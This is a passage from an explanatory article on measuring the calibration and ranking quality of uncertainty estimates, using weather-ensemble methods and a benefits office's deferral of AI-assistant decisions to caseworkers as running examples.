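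Developers can also train a model to minimise this score. *Xaurora* uses a version called the fair CRPS for its weather ensembles. Haynes and colleagues demonstrate the benefit on synthetic data in which the answer either rises steeply with the input or is exactly zero. A network trained to minimise absolute error predicted values between the two possibilities and was usually wrong, with a CRPS of 547. An ensemble trained on the CRPS had members near both possibilities and scored 37.

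The average of that ensemble was still a poor prediction. If a claimant is entitled to either 600 euros or nothing, depending on one disputed fact, 300 euros is certainly wrong. The wide spread is a good reason to call a caseworker, but the office would miss it by looking only at the average.

The score can't tell the office whether an ensemble did better because its predictions were more accurate or because its spread was more realistic. Haynes and colleagues therefore ran several tests side by side on another synthetic dataset, in which both the amount of noise and its shape changed with the input. They compared four ways of estimating uncertainty:

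- a network that predicts the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution
- a network that predicts a more flexible distribution, which can be lopsided
- a network that outputs a whole ensemble and trains on the CRPS
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with a different random set of its neurons switched off each time

| Measure | Normal distribution | Flexible distribution | CRPS ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
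| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the mean prediction (1 is perfect) | 0.847 | 0.844 | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Spread–error ratio (1 is ideal) | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.789 | 0.363 |
| Average distance from the diagonal of the spread–skill plot (0 is ideal) | 0.079 | 0.110 | 0.114 | 0.993 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.717 | 0.892 |

The methods' mean predictions are almost equally accurate, so an office that checked only accuracy would have no reason to prefer one method to another. Their uncertainty estimates are very different. Dropout's spread-to-error ratio of 0.363 means its typical error was almost three times its spread.

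The other three ratios also look low, but their points lie close to the diagonal. Haynes and colleagues average standard deviations instead of variances. This lowers the ratio when the spread varies as much as it does here, and probably explains most of the gap.

As the researchers expected, dropout did badly because they trained that network only to minimise squared error, so it never learned how noisy the answers were. Its spread could reflect epistemic uncertainty, but most of the uncertainty in this dataset was aleatoric. Haynes and colleagues recommend combining dropout with a training objective that also captures the noise.

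The same pattern appeared on a real task, predicting humidity at different heights in the atmosphere. The ratio was between 0.88 and 0.98 for the first three methods and 0.17 for dropout. Dropout's histogram had large humps at both ends. The CRPS ensemble's histogram had a slight hump at its left end, a sign that its predictions were a little too high. None of the other graphs had shown this bias.

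### A flat histogram from three wrong forecasts

Hamill used the example of a forecaster who is never right to show that a flat histogram does not prove that an ensemble is reliable. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, repeat the example with exact numbers. The best possible forecast for each day is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On a random third of days, the forecaster's distribution is centred 0.5 too high. On another third it is centred 0.5 too low, and on the rest it is centred correctly but has a standard deviation of 1.3.

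Over 10,000 simulated days, the histogram looks flat. Too many outcomes fall near the ends when the forecast is too high or too low, and too many fall in the middle when it is too wide, but these excesses almost cancel. The cumulative frequencies differ from those of a perfectly flat histogram by at most 0.0032.

The overall spread–error ratio also misses the problem, because it is 1.03, close to the ideal value of 1. A spread–skill plot reveals the problem by showing that the typical error is 1.12 on days with a spread of 1, but only 1 on days with a spread of 1.3. An office that deferred the cases with the largest spread would therefore send caseworkers the correctly centred forecasts and act on the biased ones.

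In the same simulation, a forecaster who repeats the long-run climate every day, like the one in Leutbecher's example, gets a flat histogram, just as the ideal forecaster does. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should aim for the narrowest distributions that are still calibrated, and so should check their width separately.

### Bias and unreliable answers

A ratio below 1 can also mislead. The squared error includes the square of any constant bias, so predictions that are consistently too low or too high look underdispersed even if their spread is right. In the earlier example, the squared error averaged 17.6 when the spread implied 4.4. An ensemble with the right spread would give the same result if a constant bias lowered every prediction by 36 euros. Adding 36 euros to each prediction would fix the problem, but widening the spread would leave the bias in place.

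A constant bias is easy to find and correct, because it tilts the rank histogram and the office can subtract the average error. A bias that changes from case to case is harder to identify because, as Hamill points out, it can produce the same U shape as a spread that is too small. If the assistant pays families too little and single claimants too much, the average error may be zero while the correct awards pile up at both ends of the histogram. The office would have to calculate the bias separately for each kind of claim.

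Errors in the "correct" answers have a similar effect. Suppose the ensemble is reliable, with an average variance of 4 and an expected squared error of 4.4, but the senior caseworkers' own figures are off by a standard deviation of 20 euros, or 2 in units of ten euros. This adds 4 to the measured squared error, raising it to 8.4, and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.72. The usual correction subtracts the variance of the caseworkers' errors from the measured squared error, provided that those errors are independent of the assistant's.

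The office can estimate that variance by having two caseworkers work out the same claims separately. If their mistakes are independent and equally large, the variance is half the average squared difference between their answers. For the rank histogram, the office can add random noise with this variance to each prediction before ranking them.

The distortion can go the other way if the reference answers depend on the system under test. *GenCast* follows the standard practice of checking weather forecasts against a single best estimate of the real weather, and cautions that this favours too little spread at short range. At the very start of a forecast, an ensemble would score best if every member copied that estimate, even though the estimate itself is uncertain. A benefits office would have a similar problem if its caseworkers saw the assistant's answer before writing down their own. They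 would probably repeat some of its mistakes, and the measured errors would then be too small.

### When equal spread and error mislead

Dirkson and Buehner prove that an ensemble can match its spread to its error and still be unreliable, even with no bias and perfect reference answers. If the truth is exchangeable with the members, three conditions hold:

1. The predictions and the correct answers have the same average over all cases.
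2. Each member's predictions vary from case to case as much as the correct answers do.
3. Any two members correlate with each other as strongly as a member correlates with the correct answer.

The spread–error test combines all three. The corrected variance minus the squared error has the expected value

−(Δμ)² + Δσ² − 2ΔΣ.

Δμ is the difference between the average of the members and the average of the truth, and Δσ² is the difference between their variances across cases. ΔΣ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. All three are zero for a reliable ensemble, but the total can also be zero for an unreliable one if the errors cancel.

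Dirkson and Buehner simulated such a case with 50 members and 100,000 forecasts. The truth had a variance of 1 and each member a variance of 4, so Δσ² was 3. The covariance was 3.3 between members and 1.8 between each member and the truth, so 2ΔΣ was also 3. The spread matched the error and the rank histogram was flat, but the ensemble greatly overestimated the chance of extreme values. The reliability part of the CRPS also failed to detect this kind of fault.

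For the office, this would mean networks that predict awards too far from the average. Suppose the correct awards have a standard deviation of 100 euros around their overall average. When the ensemble mean is 300 euros above that average, the correct award is typically only 163 euros above it, so the assistant overpays by 137 euros. On claims near the average, its typical error is about 15 euros. The ensemble's standard deviation is about 84 euros in both cases, which is far too large for claims near the average and too small for high ones.

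Separate histograms can expose this. If the office plots only the claims with high predicted awards, the correct answers will be in the lowest ranks. Splitting the claims requires more data, though, because with 50 claims in a group, the standard error of the outer share rises from 2.7 to 5.5 percentage points.

The problem also occurs outside simulations. Dirkson and Buehner examined two months of five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble. After they removed the bias, the spread matched the error across much of the southeastern United States, but the forecasts varied considerably more than the real temperatures. The ensemble still forecast extreme heat too often.

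Developers who misdiagnose the problem can make the forecasts worse. In another simulation, the members again vary twice as much as the truth, but the third condition holds, with both correlations at 0.9. The histogram is U-shaped and the spread is smaller than the error, so the usual advice would be to widen the ensemble. The correct remedy is to halve each prediction's distance from the overall average. The table compares the two remedies.

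| Treatment | Average variance | Average squared error | Spread–error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Add random noise to each member | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Halve the distance from the overall average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Both treatments give a perfect ratio and a flat histogram. But the noise hides the exaggeration and makes the members vary even more, while the halving cuts the squared error by 90 percent. The ensemble needed less spread, even though it looked underdispersed. Dirkson and Buehner found that when an ensemble is diagnosed with too much spread, reducing the spread is generally the right correction. When it is diagnosed with too little, increasing the spread is often wrong if the members vary more or less than the truth does.

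The proposed mean–variance–predictability decomposition measures the three conditions separately, as the difference in averages, the difference in variances and the difference between the two correlations. If the reference answers contain errors, the office first subtracts the variance of those errors from the variance of the answers. For the untreated ensemble above, the three results are 0, 3 and 0, so the developers would know to shrink the predictions. After the noise treatment, the variance difference grows to 3.6 and the correlations no longer match, so the developers would also see from these measures that adding noise was the wrong remedy.

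These numbers are still averages over all cases. Ensemble B, whose spread had nothing to do with its errors, could satisfy all three conditions, and so could a forecaster who issues the long-run distribution every day. For deferral, the office therefore also needs the spread–skill plot. It could also use the discard test, which removes the most uncertain cases step by step and checks whether the error on the rest falls.

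### Grant or refuse

Most of this does not apply to decisions with only two outcomes. Suppose ten networks put the chance that a claimant is entitled to a benefit at between 55 and 80 percent. The true answer is either 1 or 0, so it is always above or below all ten. Every claim falls in one of the outer bars, however good the probabilities are, and the histogram wrongly shows extreme underdispersion. Haynes and colleagues therefore restrict this test to numerical predictions.

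Having each network output only yes or no doesn't help much either. The true answer then ties with every correct network, so most of the histogram comes from the random choice among tied positions.

Haynes and colleagues use the spread–skill plot for yes/no outcomes, measuring both spread and error in units of probability. But if the networks all give a 50 percent chance for the household whose form never asks about the adult son, their ratio of spread to error is 0, even though 50 percent is the best estimate the form supports. The spread–error relation holds for yes/no votes coded as 1 and 0, because its derivation works for any numbers. On claims like this household's, a reliable set of ten networks would split about evenly on average, while ten that all voted the same way would be overconfident. If the networks give probabilities, the office has to compare them with observed frequencies,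 as forecasters do for rain.

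## Checking stated probabilities and the order they put cases in

The benefits office compares the assistant's stated probabilities with observed frequencies by sorting checked cases into groups with similar probabilities. For each group, it calculates the average stated probability and the share of answers that were right. A reliability diagram plots the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis, so the points for a calibrated signal lie close to the diagonal. In an example from Haynes and colleagues, a point at 0.15 and 0.4 means that a tornado occurred 40 percent of the time when the model gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance. If the stated probability is the chance that an answer is right, a point below the diagonal means overconfidence.

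Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues made this comparison for unsolved math problems in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). In August 2026 they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling, with a probability for each. The model then worked on them until September 1. The researchers dropped eight problems that already had solutions and five with faulty statements. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, with proofs or counterexamples that the proof checker Lean accepted. Its forecasts averaged 61.7 percent, but its success rate was 10.3 percent.

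| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

On a reliability diagram, all five points would lie far below the diagonal. The forecasts implied about 54 solved problems but only nine were solved, too large a gap to plausibly be bad luck.

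### Calibration error and its bins

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average size of the gap between the stated probability and the observed share in each group of cases, or bin, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. For the conjectures, the ECE is 0.513, or about 51 percentage points.

The ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.133 for one model's confidence scores with five equal-width bins and 0.156 with twenty. An office that required an ECE below 0.15 could therefore pass or fail the same model by changing the bins. However, the original scores and two corrected versions ranked in the same order under all five binning rules the study tried, so the ECE can be good enough for choosing between signals even when its exact value means little.

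The diagram can also change with the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different diagrams. Stated confidence from language models causes a further problem because it clusters on a few round numbers, which leaves many bins nearly empty (Dai and Wang, 2026, *Beyond 0–100*).

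*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that wide bins can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose half the claims in a bin have a stated 2 percent chance of error and a real chance of 6 percent, while the other half have a stated 8 percent and a real 4 percent. The stated and real averages are both 5 percent, so the bin's calibration error is zero, but the stated chances put every claim on the wrong side of the office's 5 percent threshold. Ten equal bins would put everything from 0 to 10 percent, where the office's hardest decisions are, into a single bin. The office should use narrower bins in that range, with a boundary at the threshold.

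Narrow bins need more checked cases. If 50 claims each have a true 5 percent chance of error, the observed share of errors will differ from 5 percent by an average of 2.5 points by chance. The ECE includes this difference, so even a perfectly calibrated signal gets a score above zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) analyses a version of the squared calibration error that corrects for this bias. The number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected version, and in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one. The correction improves the overall score, but it can't make up for a shortage of claims in one bin. To tell an error rate of 3 percent from one of 5 percent by two standard errors, the office needs about 500 checked claims in that bin.

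Dimitriadis and colleagues choose bins automatically. Their method sorts the cases by forecast and assumes that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. When a group has a lower observed frequency than the one before it, the method merges the two, repeating until the frequencies only rise or stay level. In the conjecture table, the last band (none of one solved) would merge with the one before it (three of eight), giving three of nine, or 33 percent. For ECMWF's rain forecasts at Niamey, the method put all forecasts from about 17 to 38 percent in one group, and it rained in 12.5 percent of those cases.

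The same paper adds consistency bands, which show how far the curve could stray from the diagonal by chance if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. An office should worry about a point outside the band, but a point inside it doesn't prove that the forecasts are calibrated, because there may be too few cases to tell.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) stress in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the assistant states a 5 percent chance of error for each claim in a group. One in six is a foreign pension claim with a real risk of 20 percent, and the rest have a risk of 2 percent. The group as a whole is perfectly calibrated. If the share of foreign pension claims doubles, the group's error rate rises to 8 percent, even though the risk for each kind of claim is unchanged.

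### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, which does not require bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

A poor score can come from badly scaled probabilities or from probabilities that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Meteorologists split the score to tell these apart, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. Take a group of cases with the same stated probability p, of which a share q turned out right. Their average score is

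q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Let b be the share of right answers over all cases. Averaging over the groups, weighted by their size, and rearranging the last term gives

Brier score = average of (p − q)² − average of (q − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term, reliability, measures the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so despite its name, a high value is bad. The second, resolution, measures how much the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and a high value is good. The third, the base-rate term, depends only on how often the answers are right. It equals the score of a forecaster who states the overall rate every time.

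These are the contributions of each band of conjectures, recalculated from the published figures:

| Stated chance of success | Contribution to reliability | Contribution to resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 0.110 | 0.0015 |
| 60–69% | 0.071 | 0.0006 |
| 70–79% | 0.059 | 0.0010 |
| 80–89% | 0.019 | 0.0068 |
| 90–99% | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.267 | 0.010 |

The base-rate term is 0.103 × 0.897 = 0.093, so the total is 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350. Khaitan and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.351. The two differ slightly because forecasts within a band are not all equal. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found larger differences, of 0.003 to 0.006, for stated confidence grouped into ten bins.

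The Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 that stating 50 percent for every problem would have scored. Stating 10.3 percent for every problem would have scored 0.093, though nobody knew that rate in advance. Haynes and colleagues use the Brier skill score, which subtracts the Brier score from this second benchmark and divides the result by the benchmark. A skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the benchmark. For the conjectures, the skill score is about −2.8.

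A raw Brier score is hard to interpret without the benchmark. If only 3 percent of the assistant's claims were wrong, a signal that gave every claim a 97 percent chance of being correct would score 0.029. That score looks excellent, but the signal would be useless for choosing which claims to review.

### What recalibration could repair

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with one that fits the observed frequencies. For the conjectures, even a crude correction, dividing every forecast by six, would have lowered the average forecast to 10.3 percent and cut the reliability term from 0.267 to about 0.007. Replacing each forecast with the success rate of its band would reduce that term to zero, leaving a Brier score of 0.083.

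That is the best these five bands allow, and it is only 0.010 better than stating 10.3 percent for every problem. Recalibration cannot add to the resolution, because it changes the forecast for each band but not which problems are in it. Even in the most successful band, the model failed more often than it succeeded, so a mathematician using the recalibrated forecasts would still find no problem on the list with a forecast above 50 percent.

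The measured resolution of 0.010 is probably too high. Even if the forecasts were unrelated to success, chance differences among five bands would produce a resolution of about 0.004. Two-thirds of the measured resolution comes from the eight problems in the 80–89 percent band, of which the model solved three. A correction fitted to these 87 problems would also need testing on new ones, since it would partly fit chance variation.

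Recalibration helps more with the ten invented claims in the earlier table. The raw signal, which understated every risk by a factor of five, has an expected Brier score of 0.094, slightly worse than the 0.090 for stating 10 percent every time. Correcting the signal lowers its score to 0.083. The three signals' costs, worked out earlier, rank in the same order.

The Brier score and the cost can rank signals differently, because the score doesn't depend on the office's threshold. Stating a 50 percent risk for a claim whose real risk is 90 percent adds 0.16 to the expected score but costs the office nothing. Stating 1 percent when the real risk is 9 percent adds only 0.0064 but costs an expected 8 euros. The office can use the score to find a signal's faults, but it should choose between signals by their cost at its threshold.

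### Measuring the order

Resolution measures whether groups differ, but not whether they differ in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a signal that assigns 0 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one is exactly backwards, yet has the highest possible resolution. Checking the ranking therefore requires a measure that depends on direction.

The usual measure of ordering is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the office, this curve plots the share of wrong answers sent to caseworkers against the share of right answers sent needlessly, as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

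In the conjecture study, nine solved and 78 unsolved problems make 702 pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem. The forecasts ranked the solved problem higher in the equivalent of about 501 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.714. Of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75 percent, four (24 percent) were solved, compared with five (7 percent) of the other 70. Someone with time for only 17 problems would have done better by following the forecasts than by picking at random.

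That conclusion is shaky because there were so few successes. Five of the nine solved problems belong to two families of closely related questions, so the nine are not independent evidence. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled whole families of problems, the 95 percent interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value for random ordering. This calculation kept the five problems with faulty statements. Only one success came from the better-known half of the list. The paper also doesn't report how much effort the model spent on each problem, and more effort on problems with high forecasts could by itself have improved the apparent ranking.

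The finding of overconfidence is much firmer. Assuming the problems are independent, the 95 percent interval for the success rate is 5.5 to 18.5 percent, and even the top of that range is less than a third of the average forecast. But the finding applies to one model in one field, on problems the model chose. Since the list excluded problems with forecasts below 50 percent, the study can't show whether the model's low forecasts are informative.

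Dividing all the forecasts by six would leave the AUROC at 0.714, because every pair keeps its order. So would squaring the probabilities, taking their logarithms or making any other change that never reverses or ties two cases. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore uses AUROC to compare signals with different scales. Rounding can change the AUROC, because it can turn an ordered pair into a tie. Merging groups, as the method of Dimitriadis and colleagues does, can also create ties.

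As with a fixed number of reviews, the order alone doesn't show where to stop. Suppose two assistants have the same AUROC, but the first assistant's claims have a 0.1 to 2 percent risk of error and the second's have a 10 to 60 percent risk. Given its costs, the office should review none of the first assistant's claims and all of the second's. To set a threshold, it needs the actual error rates at different values of the signal, which it can get only from checked cases.

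Sometimes the signal allows almost no choice of threshold. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.68 for small models that gave the maximum confidence for 87 to 97 percent of questions. With such a signal, the office could defer the few claims below the maximum or defer everything.

One confidence score can be worse calibrated than another but better at ranking cases. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation* (Du, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of scoring confidence in predictions of what a person in a kitchen will do next. The method with the largest calibration error on its top prediction kept higher accuracy when the system acted only on confident predictions.

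### Removing the most doubtful claims

The discard test measures ranking in terms closer to the office's decision. The office takes a verification set, sorts it by the signal, removes the most uncertain claims step by step and recalculates the error rate on the rest. Here is an invented result for 1,000 claims with 80 errors:

| Claims removed | Errors removed with them | Errors left | Error rate on the rest | Error rate in the latest 100 removed |
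| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 8.0% | – |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 4.4% | 40% |
| 200 | 56 | 24 | 3.0% | 16% |
| 300 | 64 | 16 | 2.3% | 8% |

If the office removed claims at random, the error rate would stay near 8 percent. Here it falls at every step, so the signal is useful for identifying errors. The first 100 claims contain half of the errors.

After the first 100 claims are reviewed, the error rate on the rest is already below 5 percent, but the office applies its cost rule to each claim, not to the average. The next 100 claims contain 16 errors, which would cost 3,200 euros if nobody caught them, while reviewing those claims costs 1,000 euros. The third hundred is also worth reviewing, because it contains eight errors that would cost 1,600 euros. If the fourth hundred contained only four errors, reviewing it would cost more than it saved, and the office would set the threshold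 at the signal's value for the 300th claim.

These figures have sampling error too. With 80 errors in the set, the share caught in the first step is 50 percent, give or take about 11 points. The eight errors in the third hundred are too few to show reliably that its true error rate is above 5 percent.

Haynes and colleagues summarise the test with two numbers. The monotonicity fraction is the share of steps at which the error does not rise, which is 1 in this example. The discard improvement is the average fall in error per step, here 1.9 percentage points. They recommend using both, because a signal can get a perfect monotonicity fraction from tiny improvements, and one large fall can produce a good average. In their synthetic test, removing more of the cases that Monte Carlo dropout rated most uncertain usually increased the error on the remaining cases, but a single large fall between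 the 80 and 90 percent steps still gave the method a positive discard improvement.

A risk–coverage curve shows the same information by plotting the error rate on the cases the system keeps against the share it keeps. For the example, the curve would include points at 8.0 percent error for full coverage and 4.4 percent for 90 percent coverage. To compare signals with one number, researchers often use the area under this curve. Franc and colleagues interpret this area as the average error rate on the kept cases, with every level of coverage counting equally.

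This average gives much more weight to errors among the most confident answers. If the most confident claim is wrong, the error rate is 100 percent when the system keeps only that claim, and the error still counts at every higher level of coverage. Among 1,000 claims, an error on the most confident one adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error on the 500th.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can reverse a comparison. On a standard set of images, one system was more accurate than another and ranked its errors better, but had a worse area under the curve because of a few very confident errors out of 446. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the measure partly penalised the system for faults in the verification set.

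Their alternative divides the number of undetected errors by all cases, including those the system passes on. An error on the most confident of 1,000 claims then counts only twice as much as one on the 500th. The area under the new curve is the rate of undetected errors, averaged over all levels of coverage. It follows directly from the AUROC and the accuracy a:

area = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

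Suppose one assistant is right on 92 percent of claims and its signal has an AUROC of 0.90, which gives an area of 0.0106. A second assistant is right on 96 percent of claims but its signal has an AUROC of only 0.80, which gives an area of 0.0085. The second lets fewer errors through on average, but an office that looked only at AUROC would have chosen the first. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 signals on six datasets, switching to the new measure changed the top three on five of the datasets. The new measure still averages over levels of coverage the office would never use, so the office should base its choice on the discard test at realistic levels.

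### A simpler ordering to beat

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims concern foreign pensions and 40 of those are wrong. The office could then match the first step of the discard test without an uncertainty signal, by sending every foreign pension claim to a caseworker. As with the rule based on the size of the award, a signal is worth adding only if it finds errors the simple rule would miss.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example of how a score can have a high AUROC because it separates easy questions from hard ones, even if it can't separate right from wrong responses to the same question. The example has two questions with ten responses each, and the score's AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question. This happens, for instance, if nine of the ten responses to an easy question are right and all ten get the same high score, while nine of the ten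 responses to a hard question are wrong and all ten get the same low score.

Bulut (2026) found the same pattern in real data in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. Earlier studies had reported that a model's internal activity early in an attempt could predict whether it would solve a maths problem. Bulut rebuilt one such predictor, which reads the model's internal state after four tokens (words or parts of words), and got an AUROC of 0.849 across all problems. Among attempts at the same problem, tested on 22 problems with 256 attempts each, the AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance.

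As a baseline, Bulut predicted each attempt's success using only the success rate of other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,315 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Many studies have only one attempt per problem, so they can only compare attempts at different problems. A high AUROC in those studies can't show whether the signal carries information about the attempt beyond the problem's difficulty.

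This is a smaller problem for deferral than it may seem, because the office decides each claim once, and a signal that picks out the hard claims is useful even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. But the office may be able to estimate difficulty from simpler information. Bulut's strongest predictor needs known results from other attempts at the same problem, which an office wouldn't have for a new claim. On a smaller set of problems, though, a baseline that used only facts known beforehand, such as the topic and the length of the question, reached 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements of the model's early activity raised that to 0.85, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, too wide to show whether they helped.

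Other signals reflect more than difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared only attempts at equally difficult questions, across nine benchmarks and four models, and stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74. Timing may explain part of the difference from Bulut's result, since a model that has finished its attempt has more to judge than one that has produced four tokens. *Pinocchio* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate whether an answer is right. Blanking out the question lowered that model's AUROC only from 0.863 to 0.805, so most of its information came from the answer. Response length alone had an AUROC of just 0.566.

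The office can run both kinds of check on its verification set. It can repeat the discard test with claims sorted by the past error rate for their type, and see how many more errors the signal catches than that ordering does for the same number of reviews. It can also calculate the AUROC separately for housing claims, foreign pensions and so on. If the signal does well overall but scores near 0.5 within each type, a list of difficult claim types would work about as well.

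## Using disagreement among trained networks

A deep ensemble gives the office several complete predictions for every claim, one from each of its networks. Developers build the ensemble by training the same network design several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so each run produces a slightly different network.

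*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017) introduced the method as a way to estimate uncertainty. In the paper's version, each network also predicts a probability distribution instead of a single value and trains on a proper scoring rule, but some later users leave this part out. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score or the CRPS, gives the best average score when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

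*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) explains that an ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions. If four networks put a claimant's chance of entitlement at 95, 95, 5 and 5 percent, the combined figure is 50 percent. Four networks that all give 50 percent produce the same average, even though they agree with one another.

Entropy tells the two apart. For a yes/no decision with probability p, it is

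H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The ensemble's total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

H(average of the members' p) = average of the members' H(p) + disagreement.

The average member uncertainty is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement, which papers also call mutual information, is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Here is the split for three invented claims:

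| Claim | Chance of entitlement from each network | Total | Average member uncertainty | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form that never asks about the adult son | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Foreign pension | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Routine claim | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Sorting by disagreement would rank the first and third claims equally. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) report that total uncertainty is the best score for limiting errors, and epistemic uncertainty for limiting regret relative to an ideal predictor. For an organisation that wants to limit both, they prove that the best score is a weighted mix that gives epistemic uncertainty at least as much weight as aleatoric uncertainty.

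They also tested fourteen methods on data with several human labels per item. Some methods ranked first on one task and last on another, so success at spotting unfamiliar inputs is a poor reason to choose a method for deferral. The benefits office wants to limit errors, so it should use the total uncertainty. For a yes/no decision, it can skip the entropy formula and sort claims by how close the average probability is to 50 percent, which gives the same order.

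### Errors that the networks share

Everything in the table depends on the networks' own outputs. If all four networks give a routine claim 95 percent for the same bad reason, the table looks no different. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, show why by writing the error of network m on case x as

error = b(x) + δₘ(x).

The term b(x) is the error that every network makes on this case, because they share the same data, design and training method. The term δₘ(x) comes from the random seed. The difference between any two networks' predictions is δ₁(x) − δ₂(x), because b(x) cancels out.

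Suppose the office's training records predate a disability supplement of 60 euros a month. Ten networks trained on those records with different seeds would predict awards about 60 euros too low for everyone who receives the supplement. If their predictions for each of these claims have a standard deviation of 10 euros, the typical error of the average prediction is √(60² + 10²/10), or 60.1 euros. With a hundred networks, the standard deviation would still be 10 euros and the error would be 60.0 euros. Only a verification set with awards calculated under the new rules would reveal the problem.

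Jain and Bates measured what this disagreement captures. On four tasks with images and news articles, they trained networks with different seeds on many reweighted copies of the training data, to imitate drawing fresh datasets. Changing the data contributed 0.21 to 0.55 times as much epistemic uncertainty as changing the seed. An ordinary deep ensemble, which changes only the seed, captured 83 to 94 percent of the seed's part, so it seems to capture between about half and four-fifths of the two parts combined. The share was lowest on a set of only 900 skin images. Their theory also assumes that the network can represent the true relationship, so the calculation leaves out shared errors of the supplement kind.

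Some of the error that the networks share may appear in their noise estimates instead of their disagreement. *Position* (2025) trained a deep ensemble on synthetic data with almost no noise but a systematic bias in the predictions. Disagreement stayed low, while the noise estimates rose to absorb the bias. This is another argument for basing deferral on total uncertainty, at least when each network estimates noise and the bias was already visible in the training data.

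Making the networks more independent helps, but it may still leave them very overconfident. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a robot's prediction model whose published ensemble members share part of one network. Training the networks separately halved the overconfidence. But 100 steps ahead, their errors were still 5.2 times what the spread of their predictions implied, and intervals that should have contained 68 percent of outcomes contained 15 percent.

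Networks trained separately can still make similar predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks for connected data, such as road traffic, barely disagreed even when the data shifted and their errors grew. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes one way this can happen. If each member is itself an average of many smaller models, their random differences largely cancel out, which makes the members more alike. In random forests, disagreement between forests fell as the number of trees in each forest rose. The total error doesn't have to fall with disagreement, although *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that as language models grow, the part of the error that disagreement doesn't reveal shrinks faster than the disagreement.

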